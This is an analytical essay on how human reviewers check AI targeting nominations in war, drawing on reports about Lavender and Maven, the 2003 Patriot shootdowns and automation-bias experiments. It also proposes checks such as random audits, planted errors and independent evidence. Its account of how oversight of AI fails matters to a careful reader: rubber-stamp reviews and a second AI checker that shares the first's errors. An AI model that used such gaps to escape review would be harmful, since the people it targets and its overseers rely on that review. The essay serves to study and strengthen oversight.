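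A high rejection rate does not prove that a review is working. The careful reviewer rejects 170 of the 1,000 names. Rejecting 170 names at random would leave the share of wrong names at 10%, because it would remove right and wrong names in equal proportion. Under the formula, a review lowers that share only if *d* is greater than *r*.

Careful review has a military drawback, since the second reviewer spares 90 militants to save 70 people whom the first would have approved. How much that matters depends on what the army does next. An officer called C. told +972 Magazine that when an attack on a junior operative did not go ahead, staff immediately moved on to the next one. "Because of the system, the targets never end," he said. If the army has thousands of names left but too few bombs or aircraft to strike them all, rejecting a real junior militant may make very little military difference.

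### When the reviewer and the system make the same mistake

A conscientious reviewer can still catch very few wrong targets. The people a system wrongly marks are the few civilians whose data look most like a militant's, and a reviewer who looks at the same data will see the same resemblance.

In the invented example, 9,700 nominations are wrong. Say a reviewer would suspect 5% of ordinary civilians after reading their call records. If his suspicions were unrelated to the model's errors, he would suspect only 485 of the 9,700 and catch the other 9,215, a catch rate of 0.95. But his judgments and the model's output are based on the same records. He would suspect 48,500 civilians in total, and they could include nearly all of the 9,700, which would put his catch rate close to zero.

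When a reviewer tends to make the same mistakes as the AI, statisticians call their errors correlated. Correlation makes it easy to overestimate the reviewer, because a test on ordinary civilians would show that he clears 95% of them whether or not the errors are correlated. A second reviewer at the same screen would not help much, since he would probably make the same mistakes.

The voice check in Gaza used information that the score apparently did not, but it could only rule out women. If a woman had the phone in one of every ten wrong nominations, the check's catch rate would be at most 0.1.

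Evidence from a separate source can catch many more wrong targets. The Israeli army reportedly reduced the number of pieces of human intelligence it required to support a Lavender prediction from two to one. Suppose an informant would wrongly support a wrong nomination 20% of the time. Requiring support from one informant would catch 80% of wrong nominations, and requiring it from two independent informants would catch 96%, so dropping the second would let through five times as many. If 10% of nominations start out wrong and the rule rejects no real militants, 2.2% of approved names would be wrong with one informant and 0.4% with two.

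Requiring two informants helps less if they are not independent. It would also exclude some real fighters, because many junior men would be known to only one informant or none.

### Twenty seconds or an hour

Reviewing 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, which about 17 people could finish in one 12-hour shift. If each name takes an hour, the review takes 37,000 hours, or 180 times as long. Officers short of time would understandably notice the time saved by the faster review first.

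The comparison changes if we divide the extra time by the number of extra mistakes it removes. Suppose 3,700 of the names are wrong, and the short check catches 10% of them while the long one catches 80%. The short check would remove 370 people from the list and the long check 2,960. The extra 36,800 hours would therefore spare another 2,590 people, at about 14 hours each. In Gaza, a strike on a wrongly nominated man could also kill his family and neighbours.

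These catch rates are assumptions, and a reviewer who spent an hour on the same call records would not catch 80% of the wrong targets. If the extra time raised the catch rate only from 10% to 20%, each additional person spared would take about 99 hours. Without better evidence, longer reviews would spare very few people for the hours they take.

### The argument that human targeting is just as wrong

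One officer who used Lavender told +972 Magazine that the protocol was to go ahead even when officers weren't certain about a particular person, because "you know that statistically it's fine." A source identified as B. trusted the machine's judgment more than that of a grieving soldier.

If human analysts are wrong about 15% of the people they nominate, and a system with a quick review is wrong about 9%, the system will put fewer wrong people on a list of the same length. Refusing to use it because it is a machine would then lead to more innocent deaths. Just Security also points out that informants and soldiers who call in air strikes make mistakes.

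But the machine's list was much longer. If Israel's prewar list of a few dozen people had 50 names and 15% were wrong, it contained seven or eight wrong targets. A list of 37,000 names with 10% wrong contains 3,700. An officer could reply that the longer list also contains far more real fighters. That may be a good military reason to use it, but it doesn't support the claim that the machine spares civilians.

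A similar error rate among unaided analysts would not justify a weak review if a reviewer with separate evidence can cut the share of wrong targets from 9.1% to 2.4%.

Above all, nobody has published the comparison the argument depends on. The question predates Lavender. In 2008 the US National Research Council concluded that automated identification of terrorists was "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable". *NRC Report Data Mining Won't Find the Terrorists* (2008), a post on the blog The Noisy Channel, replied that the real issue was whether data mining worked better than the alternatives.

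To find out, an army would need to take a random sample of nominations from analysts and from the system, covering the same place and period and using the same definition of a lawful target. Reviewers who did not know which method had produced each name would then judge it using evidence that neither method had used. The army would also need to record how many real militants each method missed, how long each took, and who died in the strikes.

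The people counting deaths cannot calculate how often targeting was wrong if they cannot agree on which of the dead were civilians. The Obama administration estimated that almost eight years of strikes outside conventional war zones had killed between 64 and 117 non-combatants, while independent estimates ranged from 207 to 801, according to E-International Relations. RUSI adds that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims about Israel's systems unless the army opens those systems to inspection.

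The sample would also have to be larger than the one reportedly used to approve Lavender. With 300 names from each method, an army could easily miss a difference between error rates of 10% and 15%. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the army would need about 700 names from each. Even at five hours per name, checking all 1,400 would take 7,000 hours, less than a fifth of the time needed to check each of the 37,000 for one hour.

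## Why do reviewers accept wrong recommendations?

Some reviewers approve a wrong target because they overlook evidence on the screen, and others because the screen doesn't show the evidence that would have changed their minds. Psychologists have mostly studied people who had the evidence and did not use it. They use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking, and "algorithm aversion" for the tendency to reject good output because it came from a machine.

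### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin's *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public in nine countries. The cadets took part in May 2025. The public's answers came from a 2022 survey, from which the researchers kept only people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from its wing taper, wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they played ten more, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and parts of the aircraft obscured. In most rounds, after they answered, they received advice from what the researchers described as an AI algorithm or a human analyst. They could then keep or change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

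The main results come from the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets changed their answer to match it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjustment for age, sex, skill at the task, and background and beliefs about AI. The paper's unadjusted figures, 3.9% and 9.0%, are lower because they are shares of all easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right.

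The researchers did not count a cadet as following bad advice if he had already made the same mistake as the machine, because he had no answer to change. The 92% figure is therefore not the share of wrong recommendations that the cadets caught.

Kahn and colleagues think military training and education about AI probably explain the cadets' advantage, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, which is close to chance. People who are guessing have little reason to prefer their own answer to a machine's, but the cadets' advantage remained after the adjustment for skill.

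Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers told them that the adviser had been extensively tested, and whether the adviser was human made little difference. Trusting a tested adviser more is normally sensible, but in this experiment the label had no connection with whether a particular piece of advice was right. The 90% figure for Lavender likewise did not help reviewers judge whether any particular name was correct.

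### A little knowledge and a confident robot

The 2022 survey comes from an earlier study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which gave the same aircraft task to 9,000 adults. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little more experience were prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their own competence. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, so the top group probably contained few experts. If soldiers follow the same pattern, a short course on AI could make a wary reviewer overconfident.

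*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much more deference. In its first experiment, 135 people played a simulated drone mission with 12 trials. In every trial, eight grey images appeared for 650 milliseconds each, marked with a symbol for enemy or ally. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall whether it was an enemy or an ally. A humanlike robot agreed or disagreed with the answer at random. The participant then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

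When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72% to 54%. They reversed the decision to kill or spare in 62% of these cases. When it agreed, they became more confident and almost never changed their minds, although the robot agreed and disagreed at random. People who thought the robot was intelligent deferred to it more. In a second experiment with virtual robots, participants again reversed most of their decisions when the robot disagreed.

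Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, but the participants had some reason to defer to the robot. They could not look at the symbol again, their average confidence in their first answers was only 55 out of 100, and nobody had told them that the advice was random. The robot had also introduced itself as fallible but programmed to process imagery. The participants were wrong to assume that it was good at the task, but they could not discover this because they never learned which answers were right.

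Kahn and colleagues left their harder rounds out of the test for automation bias because one feature was completely hidden and nobody could verify the advice by eye. Those rounds are a better comparison than the cadets' easier rounds for a reviewer who sees only a score and cannot check the underlying data.

### When people reject good advice

The strongest evidence that soldiers do not simply defer to machines comes from Israel. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, describes two experiments with a close replica of a military targeting system. The participants were 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the paper's abstract, as reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

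In one study, participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, especially if they expected heavy civilian harm. More detailed information removed the difference. The researchers found no automation bias, but Shereshevsky (2026) cautions in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that this is a single study with clear limitations.

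These results seem to conflict with the 20-second approvals that officers described in Gaza, but they don't rule them out, because a soldier can trust software less than he trusts an intelligence officer and still approve most of what it recommends. Kahn and colleagues do think the early reports of decisions taken in seconds were probably wrong. A lower approval rate also doesn't show that participants were better at spotting wrong targets.

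American officers also have reservations about AI. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer rated trust in AI systems in a series of imaginary scenarios, which varied nine features. The main effects, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

| Feature of the system | Change in trust |
|---|---|
| Maximum rather than moderate precision | +0.11 |
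| International regulation rather than none | +0.09 |
| Full autonomy rather than shared control | −0.09 |
| Highest rather than lowest civilian deaths | −0.31 |

The officers cared about civilian deaths, but Lushenko told them what harm each imaginary system caused. A reviewer with a false file lacks that information. An officer who would refuse to use a system that kills many civilians may still approve a strike on a family home that the file lists as a command post.

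Other studies have found little deference of any kind. In experiments reported by the Australian Army Research Centre, AI advice made no detectable difference, apparently because participants were confident in what they could perceive for themselves. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical decisions in the military, several participants doubted that a computer could understand morality, and none mentioned following it blindly. The field study is weaker evidence, because people may not notice their own blind obedience and few would admit to it.

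Kahn and colleagues also report that both cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would make algorithm aversion far more common than automation bias. This number almost certainly overstates distrust. Only about half of the trials contained correct advice, so people would have had to reject nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. The figure seems to include everyone who kept an answer that was already right. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own first answer.

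Rejecting good advice can be as deadly as accepting bad advice. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

The experiments are less contradictory than they first appear. People seem to defer to a machine when they are unsure of their own judgment, think the machine is competent and cannot check its advice. They seem to resist when they trust what they can see for themselves or when the advice seems likely to kill many civilians. High stakes alone do not make people resist, since Holbrook and colleagues' participants deferred even after being reminded that mistakes could kill children. A reviewer who sees a score he cannot interpret and a high estimate of civilian deaths has reasons both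 to defer and to resist, but if the estimate is wrongly low, he loses one of his main reasons to hesitate.

### What weakens a review over time

**The system is usually right.** In a 2016 review quoted by Kahn and colleagues, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera reported that people made significantly more automation bias errors with consistently very accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A person who keeps finding nothing wrong has less reason to keep checking. The officers who used Lavender said they had dropped their extra checks because the system seemed to be right most of the time.

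A more accurate system can lead to fewer wrong approvals even if the reviewer becomes less careful. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 nominations are wrong and the reviewer catches half, so 50 get through. An improved system makes only 20 errors per 1,000, but the reviewer has relaxed and catches two, so 18 get through. The army is better off with the improved system, but the review is not much of a safeguard.

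**When errors are rare, most doubts are false alarms, so reviewers may stop trusting them.** Suppose a reviewer rejects 80% of wrong nominations and 10% of correct ones. If 10% of nominations are wrong, his doubts are correct almost half the time. If only 1% are wrong, he catches eight errors in every 1,000 nominations but also rejects 99 correct ones, so his doubts are correct only about 7% of the time. He could reasonably conclude that his suspicions are worthless, even though his ability to spot an error hasn't changed. His colleagues may conclude this sooner, because they see him delay 99 correct nominations.

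A reviewer cannot learn about the mistakes he approved if his army records everyone it kills as a militant.

**Rejecting takes more work.** A reviewer can accept a nomination with a click, but usually has to find a reason to reject it. An Israeli officer might have had to take an extra step to play a call or read a transcript, then defend his doubts to someone who wanted the target. In the aircraft experiment, accepting and rejecting took the same effort.

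Reluctance to kill might make reviewers less likely to accept a wrong target. Holbrook and colleagues found that participants who had first identified allies were less likely to change their minds than those who had first identified enemies. But those participants chose whether to fire the missile, whereas an analyst who forwards the fortieth name of the day to a commander may not feel that he is deciding to kill anyone.

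**Superiors want more targets.** Under a daily quota, every rejection means somebody must find another name. Lushenko notes that military leaders set their subordinates' habits, including in adopting AI, and that people sometimes come to trust a system by watching others use it. A new reviewer whose colleagues approve nearly everything would probably assume they have good reasons.

**Reviewers may assume that someone else has checked.** An analyst may expect a lawyer to object to a bad target, while the lawyer assumes that the analyst has verified the facts. Software can seem like another checker, as Maven did to some Central Command staff before the Minab strike. Lushenko found that officers who favoured congressional approval of military AI trusted the technology more, though the statistical evidence was weak. He suggests that political approval may help shield commanders from blame. Sharing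 responsibility could make people more comfortable with a decision without making anyone more likely to examine the evidence.

### How close are the experiments to target review?

Experiments can show that people sometimes follow bad advice they could have checked, but not what share of wrong recommendations an army's reviewers would catch. The aircraft survey took the cadets a median of 12 minutes, so it couldn't test whether reviewers get bored over weeks of mostly correct recommendations. Its advice was also wrong about half the time, while a working system might be wrong in one case out of ten. If Lyell and Coiera are right about consistently accurate systems, this difference means that reviewers would catch a smaller share of errors in practice than in the laboratory.

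Participants in the aircraft and drone experiments also gave their own answers before hearing the machine's. A reviewer of a Lavender nomination started with the machine's answer, so he might never have formed an independent opinion.

The aircraft experiment also could not measure errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because the system gave no warning. The staff who expected Maven to detect old data may have made this kind of error. Intelligence officers, however, know more about their work than the student volunteers knew about aircraft, and may notice oddities that a volunteer would miss. The Israeli experiments had a more realistic screen and military participants, but no approval led to a real strike.

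### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets. Patriot is a ground-based system that fires interceptors at incoming missiles, and its software classifies what its radar detects. Like target reviewers, its operators had to decide whether to accept a machine's identification, though they were defending themselves and had far less time.

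The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes the first case. Before dawn on 23 March, local time, a Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot crew's radar displayed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. It appeared to be coming straight at the crew, who had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The battery sent an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, which friendly aircraft answer automatically. The crew received no reply and fired, killing both British airmen.

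The Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had a fault, probably a power failure, and the cockpit displayed no warning. The software counted the lack of an IFF reply among the signs of a hostile missile, so the fault helped to produce the wrong classification. It also defeated the reviewing crew's check, because the missing reply seemed to confirm the classification but was evidence the software had already counted.

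Other information existed but had not reached the crew. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. Nobody had loaded the codes for a second IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. The British board of inquiry thought that a better picture of the surrounding airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft.

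The board also criticised the software's programmers for using broad criteria, based on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, that the Tornado's descent fitted. It criticised the training too, because crews had learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, but had learned little about recognising false alarms. If this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed, but waiting could have killed the crew if the symbol had been correct.

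US Central Command's investigation found that the crew had fired in perceived self-defence and followed its procedures and rules of engagement. The investigation found no negligence, and nobody was charged or disciplined, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

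The second shootdown killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot flying an F/A-18 (MIT Technology Review, *Preventing "Fratricide"*, 2005). The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed both incidents and found that Patriot's largely automatic procedures did not fit the war. They would have suited a heavy missile attack, but the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles during a month in which coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights.

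The skies were so crowded that even if the software had mistaken a friendly aircraft for a missile on only one flight in 5,000, it would have produced about eight false missiles, nearly as many as the real ones. The crews had good reason to trust it against real missiles, since the Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine engagements successful and the other probably so. But that record did not measure how well the software recognised friendly aircraft.

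The Defense Science Board recommended more operator oversight and control. An Army Research Laboratory team had made a similar recommendation and also wanted the army to reconsider how much expertise a Patriot crew needs, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone*. More control alone would not have been enough in the Tornado case, because the crew could already decline to fire but had almost no basis for refusing.

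### Inattention and missing information

The Patriot crew trusted a machine that was wrong, as their instructors had taught them to do. Kahn and colleagues argue that when an organisation tells its staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the organisation's decision causes the resulting error, not the operator's automation bias. The same would apply to an Israeli officer who followed the reported general approval of Lavender's lists.

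To understand why a reviewer accepted a wrong recommendation, we can ask whether a rested and conscientious colleague with the same screen, time and means of finding out more would have accepted it too. If the colleague would probably have caught the mistake, the reviewer was careless or under too much pressure to notice it. But asking reviewers to pay more attention will not help if the colleague would have made the same decision.

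| Mistake | What the person could see | What could have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Students treated as militants | A file containing a list titled "finals" | Reading the title |
| A taxi driver with a fighter's old number | A high score and a man's voice on a call | An older recording of the fighter |
| The school at Minab | An old database entry and old imagery | A new image or an internet search |
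| The Tornado | A missile symbol and no IFF reply | A fuller picture of the airspace, or waiting |
| An aircraft with one feature hidden | The remaining features and the machine's advice | Nothing available to the participant |

The student list is the clearest evidence that more care can help, because the clue was in the file and one officer found it. The hidden aircraft feature is the clearest counterexample, because participants could not have found it however hard they concentrated, and anyone who rejected the advice would have been guessing.

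Minab is harder to classify because the evidence was not in the target file, but the reviewers could have found it elsewhere. Whether they were careless depends partly on whether they had been assigned to look beyond the file and had time to do so. An army could easily blame them for inattention even if its procedure had never required them to search.

The taxi driver's case shows how a reviewer's inattention can hide the fact that the file lacks necessary information. An officer who approved him as a target after 20 seconds would probably have been careless. But if an investigator noticed only how short the review was, they would recommend a longer one, and the next reviewer would spend an hour on a file that still contained no evidence that the phone had changed hands.

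## What can a reviewer check without reading everything?

Many proposals for better review would have someone who can't read everything look for the few pieces of evidence most likely to expose a mistake. For example, spending ten minutes with an old recording of the fighter could help the taxi driver more than spending an hour rereading his file. Other proposals would measure how many mistakes reviewers miss, so that an army could find out whether its review works.

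Researchers have tested some of these methods on volunteers who judged car prices, exam answers and news articles. The results help compare the methods, but an intelligence officer could catch a quite different share of errors.

### Evidence the model did not use

Corroboration works best against errors in the system's own data, because a false phone record does not change what is in a separate source, such as an old voice recording. A reviewer could look up the address of the building on the market street in a business directory within minutes. A new satellite image may take hours or days, and an informant may never answer.

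The second source also has to be independent of the first. If an informant talks to two agencies, each may treat the other's report as confirmation. Software that combines several kinds of data creates a similar problem. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI system that combined photographs and specifications. Some participants could see the system's separate conclusions from the photographs and from the specifications. These participants followed the advice more often when the two conclusions agreed, whether the advice was right or wrong, but seeing a conflict made no difference.

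It was reasonable to trust the agreement, because many real systems are probably right more often when their separate conclusions agree. In the study, the researchers had chosen the cars so that the system was right 75% of the time whether the conclusions agreed or conflicted. The finding about conflict is more worrying, because a reviewer might approve a strike even though the screen shows that the phone data and the drone footage disagree. An army could forbid approval until somebody has resolved the conflict. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate conclusions only when they conflict, and telling people what the conflict means for the system's reliability.

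### Dates and sources on each item

A reviewer can read an item's provenance in seconds if the screen shows where the item came from, when it was collected, and when someone last checked that it was true. The date of the last check must be separate from the date of the last edit, or a clerk who corrects the spelling of a street will make a ten-year-old record look recently checked.

Different facts also need different expiry dates, because a phone can change hands in a day while a barracks may remain a barracks for decades. If the screen only displays a warning and half the records are old, reviewers will soon learn to ignore the warning. Blocking approval until someone has rechecked the expired item would be safer. Most of the extra work would fall on the analysts who have to date and recheck thousands of records.

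Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, tested a related idea on data about website visits. Readers could hover over a figure in a chatbot's answer to see the steps that produced it. In the first of two experiments, each with 90 people, every claim was right, and people rated the claims as more accurate with this feature than with no explanation. In the second, some claims were wrong, and people rated those claims as less accurate when they had the feature.

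That is encouraging, though Law and colleagues were testing their own technique, and the errors were in the claims, not in the underlying data. A reviewer could use a similar link to discover that "three sources" all lead back to one informant, but not that the informant had lied.

### Do explanations help people find mistakes?

Software can also explain its recommendation in a paragraph. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared such explanations with other kinds of help. In the study, 162 members of the public checked AI-generated answers about three science articles. The researchers had made about 30% of the answers wrong. One group had the full article, another had three passages picked out by search software, and a third had a language model's explanation of whether the answer was right.

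| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per answer | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught | about 74% | about 81% | about 40% |
| Right answers rejected | about 9% | about 16% | about 2% |

The last two rows are calculated from the paper's averages for acceptance and accuracy. People with the AI explanation were the fastest and caught by far the fewest errors. Their overall accuracy was still 81%, against 86% for people with the full article, because they accepted nearly all the right answers. A test that measured only overall accuracy would have missed most of the difference in how many errors people caught.

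The passages are a good compromise for checking simple facts. When answers summarised or listed several points, people with the full article did best, though their lead over the passages group could have been due to chance. A short extract from a target file could leave out something the reviewer needs, such as the shopkeeper's complaint that his tinned tomatoes were late.

A screen could instead show the strongest evidence on each side. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants judged AI answers to science and mathematics problems that most of them could not solve. Half the answers were wrong. People accepted 54.2% of the wrong answers with no explanation, 58.0% with an argument for the answer, and 46.9% with arguments for and against. They also accepted more of the right answers with arguments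 for and against than with no explanation.

Each group had only 25 people, who judged four wrong answers each, so a seven-point gap could easily be due to chance. Even if the benefit is real, people given both arguments still accepted nearly half the wrong answers. The method also depends on what is in the file. Nothing in the taxi driver's file counts against him, and an empty "against" column might reassure the reviewer.

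Other research on explanations is mixed. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching between a person's own answer and the AI's by 12%. Mishra and colleagues also found that explanations made decisions more accurate. But in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people found explanations helpful, although the type of explanation had no effect on their confidence or trust. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), which is sceptical of explanations, cites a study of 457 clinicians in which a biased AI with explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points.

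Some of this disagreement probably arises because "explanation" can mean either a pointer to evidence or an argument for accepting the answer. Pointers seem safer than arguments. The research gives little reason to expect that a drafted legal justification, like those Claude reportedly writes in Maven, would help a reviewer find mistakes.

Reviewers also have to open the evidence for it to help. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking experiment, participants who trusted the AI more followed its advice more and used the evidence less. The correlation was modest, but it suggests that a link to the recording will help least when a reviewer already trusts the score.

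### Scores that someone has tested

A confidence score is useful only if somebody has compared it with outcomes. To test a score of 80, an army would investigate a sample of nominations with that score, using evidence the system did not have, and see whether about 80% were right. The experimental Air Force system would have failed this test because it gave 90% confidence but was right about 25% of the time.

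Tested scores also let the system withhold nominations when its evidence is weak. Suppose it makes 500 nominations in a day. In tests, nominations with scores like those of the first 300 were right 95% of the time, and those with scores like the other 200 were right 70% of the time. At those rates, the first group contains 15 wrong nominations and the second contains 60. If the system withholds the second group, the share of wrong nominations falls from 15% to 5%. The army loses 140 real targets, but its reviewers spend no time on the 200 withheld nominations.

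Showing the score to a reviewer helps less. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people doing visual tasks were most accurate when they saw the AI's predicted probabilities, but the differences between displays were not statistically significant. Palod and colleagues cite earlier work in which confidence scores improved people's trust but not their decisions, because they could not tell which of several answers with the same score was wrong. A test of scores, like the Lavender sample, can also miss failures on one group and go out of date.

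### A second AI as checker

A second AI could examine every nomination, but it will probably agree with the first if both read the same false database.

Suppose 50 of 500 nominations are wrong, and the second AI catches 80% of errors that are unrelated to its own. If all 50 errors are unrelated to its own, it misses 10. If 30 of them come from an old database that both systems use, it misses those 30 and 4 of the other 20, for a total of 34. The reviewer may then check less carefully because the two systems agree.

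Irons and colleagues told the group with explanations that "a different AI" would check each answer, but one model, GPT-OSS:20B, wrote both the answers and the explanations. They instructed it to justify each answer, although it sometimes explained why an answer was wrong instead. The study is therefore a realistic test of how people respond to a bad AI checker, but a poor test of what a good one could do.

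Buying the second model from another company would not guarantee that its mistakes are independent of the first's, since both may have been trained on much of the same data. An army could measure the overlap by testing both models on the same set of known errors. If each misses 20% and their mistakes are unrelated, about 4% of the errors will get past both. If 15% get past both, most of the errors that one model misses are also missed by the other.

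A second AI would be more useful with different data and a narrower job. It could search business listings, school websites and recent images for reasons to doubt a nomination, with no power to approve one. The feature Palantir added to Maven after the Minab strike does part of this. The army would also have to count how often the second AI's objections were right.

### Random samples and planted errors

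Staff could choose some nominations at random each day and investigate them fully. They would decide in advance how many errors halt approvals for the whole batch. Without such a rule, officers who need targets will be tempted to explain the errors away.

Suppose reviewers check a random 30 of each day's 500 nominations and stop work if four or more are wrong. They would stop on about 88% of days if 20% of the nominations are wrong, and on about one day in 18 if 5% are wrong. At 10%, they would stop on only about a third of days, so an army that considers that error rate unacceptable needs a larger sample or a stricter rule.

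Checking 30 nominations a day at two hours each takes 60 hours. The sample can reveal a fault that affects many nominations, such as a bad software update, but it does not protect a wrongly nominated person outside it. If 2% of the nominations are rescue workers, a sample of 30 will often contain none, so staff should draw extra names from groups that the system may confuse with fighters. The army reportedly used its check of several hundred Lavender names to justify dropping later checks. Staff could use a daily sample to tell when to resume them.

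Staff can measure how well reviewers catch errors, though not how often the software makes them, by adding nominations they know are wrong and counting how many the reviewers reject. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by adding pictures of weapons to X-ray images. Eight planted nominations a day would give 200 in 25 days. If reviewers caught half of them, the estimated catch rate would be accurate to within about seven percentage points. With 20 reviewers, each would see only about ten planted nominations, far too few to judge an individual.

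Irons and colleagues applied the same principle by having a model write plausible wrong answers, then editing them to match the right ones in format and detail. An army would need to make its planted nominations similarly plausible, because reviewers may easily reject a hospital planted as a test and still approve every taxi driver with a second-hand phone. It would also need a technical block on strikes against planted nominations, since otherwise a reviewer who missed one could get someone killed.

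### How much time each nomination gets

If reviewers cannot study every nomination, they could spend longer on those that put civilians at risk, such as a strike on a block of flats. They could then discover that relatives have moved in or that the fighter has left. But someone has to recognise the risk first. The Minab database entry described a military facility, so a rule that relied on it might have given the school only a quick review. Staff should therefore use separate maps and recent images to decide which nominations need a deeper review.

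*Testing the Limits*, by Shoker and Dorsey, describes an American attempt to speed up the validation of information about civilian surroundings. The Pentagon says its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence developed a map layer of these surroundings for Maven, along with an AI assistant. In an Army exercise, the two tools reportedly cut validation time by 97%. That would reduce an hour's work to under two minutes, making it possible to check every nomination. Nobody has independently verified the figure, and it doesn't measure accuracy. The centre's staff fell from roughly 40 to nine during 2025.

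An army could also cap the number of nominations at the hours reviewers have divided by the hours a proper review takes. Reviewers would then not have less time for each name when the system produced names faster, though the cap would not catch errors itself. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI output quickly. A cap would remove some of that pressure, unless commanders raised it by deciding that five minutes was enough for a proper review.

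### The five-second proposal

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a policy group, wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the minimum when a mission required it, but would have to notify Congress. Defensive systems that must react faster, such as those that shoot down incoming rockets, would be exempt.

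ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* explains the number. In studies of drivers taking back control from automated cars, people needed at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of the situation. Their understanding improved until about seven seconds and only slightly after that. For an upper limit, ARI cites combat identification research in which position updates delayed by about ten seconds made people worse at telling friend from foe.

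Neither comparison fits target review well. A driver can look up and see the road, but a reviewer looking at a false record sees the same record after three seconds or seven. The combat research was about old position data, not about giving someone longer to think. ARI says the Patriot operator had less than ten seconds before the Tornado shootdown. The British board of inquiry put the crew's decision time at about a minute, but even with that long, the crew lacked the information they needed.

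The five-second rule would change almost nothing for nominations prepared in advance. B.'s 20-second check in Gaza was four times as long. At five seconds each, 500 nominations would take one reviewer 42 minutes, or 20 reviewers about two minutes. The rule makes more sense for the weapons ARI mainly has in mind, because it would stop a machine from firing before anyone could react, and officers would have to justify removing the person.

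ARI itself says that time is necessary but not sufficient, and that operators also need training, good displays and commanders who encourage them to question the machine. It would allow longer minimum review times where many civilians are nearby. Requiring reviewers to complete specific work, such as finding one outside source, would improve target review more than requiring them to spend a minimum number of seconds.

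### Dissent, feedback and trained judgment

Commanders could assign someone to argue against each important nomination. The dissenter might ask whether the fighter still has his phone, or what else the crates could contain. This takes another person's time, perhaps an hour for a difficult case. The dissenter also needs evidence that the first reviewer did not have.

The dissenter's role can become a formality, especially if everyone knows the strike will go ahead. It can also make the first reviewer less careful. When Gaube and colleagues applied their oversight template to hiring, they found a risk that two overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. Giving the dissenter a specific task, such as searching outside the file, would reduce that risk.

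Investigations after strikes help the next reviewer. Assessors would choose some strikes at random and use evidence that played no part in nominating the target to establish who died. They should also follow up some rejected nominations, or the army won't learn how many real targets its reviewers reject. Each case might take hours or weeks, and the army may have no access to the site. The corrected result also has to reach the reviewer and be added to the model's training data.

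Experienced reviewers may learn how a system behaves even if nobody can explain how it works. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, compare this to how an animal handler learns to read small signs in an animal's behavior. A well-trained officer may notice that something is odd before she can say why. She may also see reasons for restraint that a target file leaves out, such as that an enemy soldier is bathing and poses no immediate threat.

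Wood and Rebera treat judgment as a limited resource that fatigue, stress and overload can exhaust. By default, they would not use an opaque system. But a commander might turn to one if she would otherwise use up the judgment she needs for other decisions, and people or more predictable software could not relieve her.

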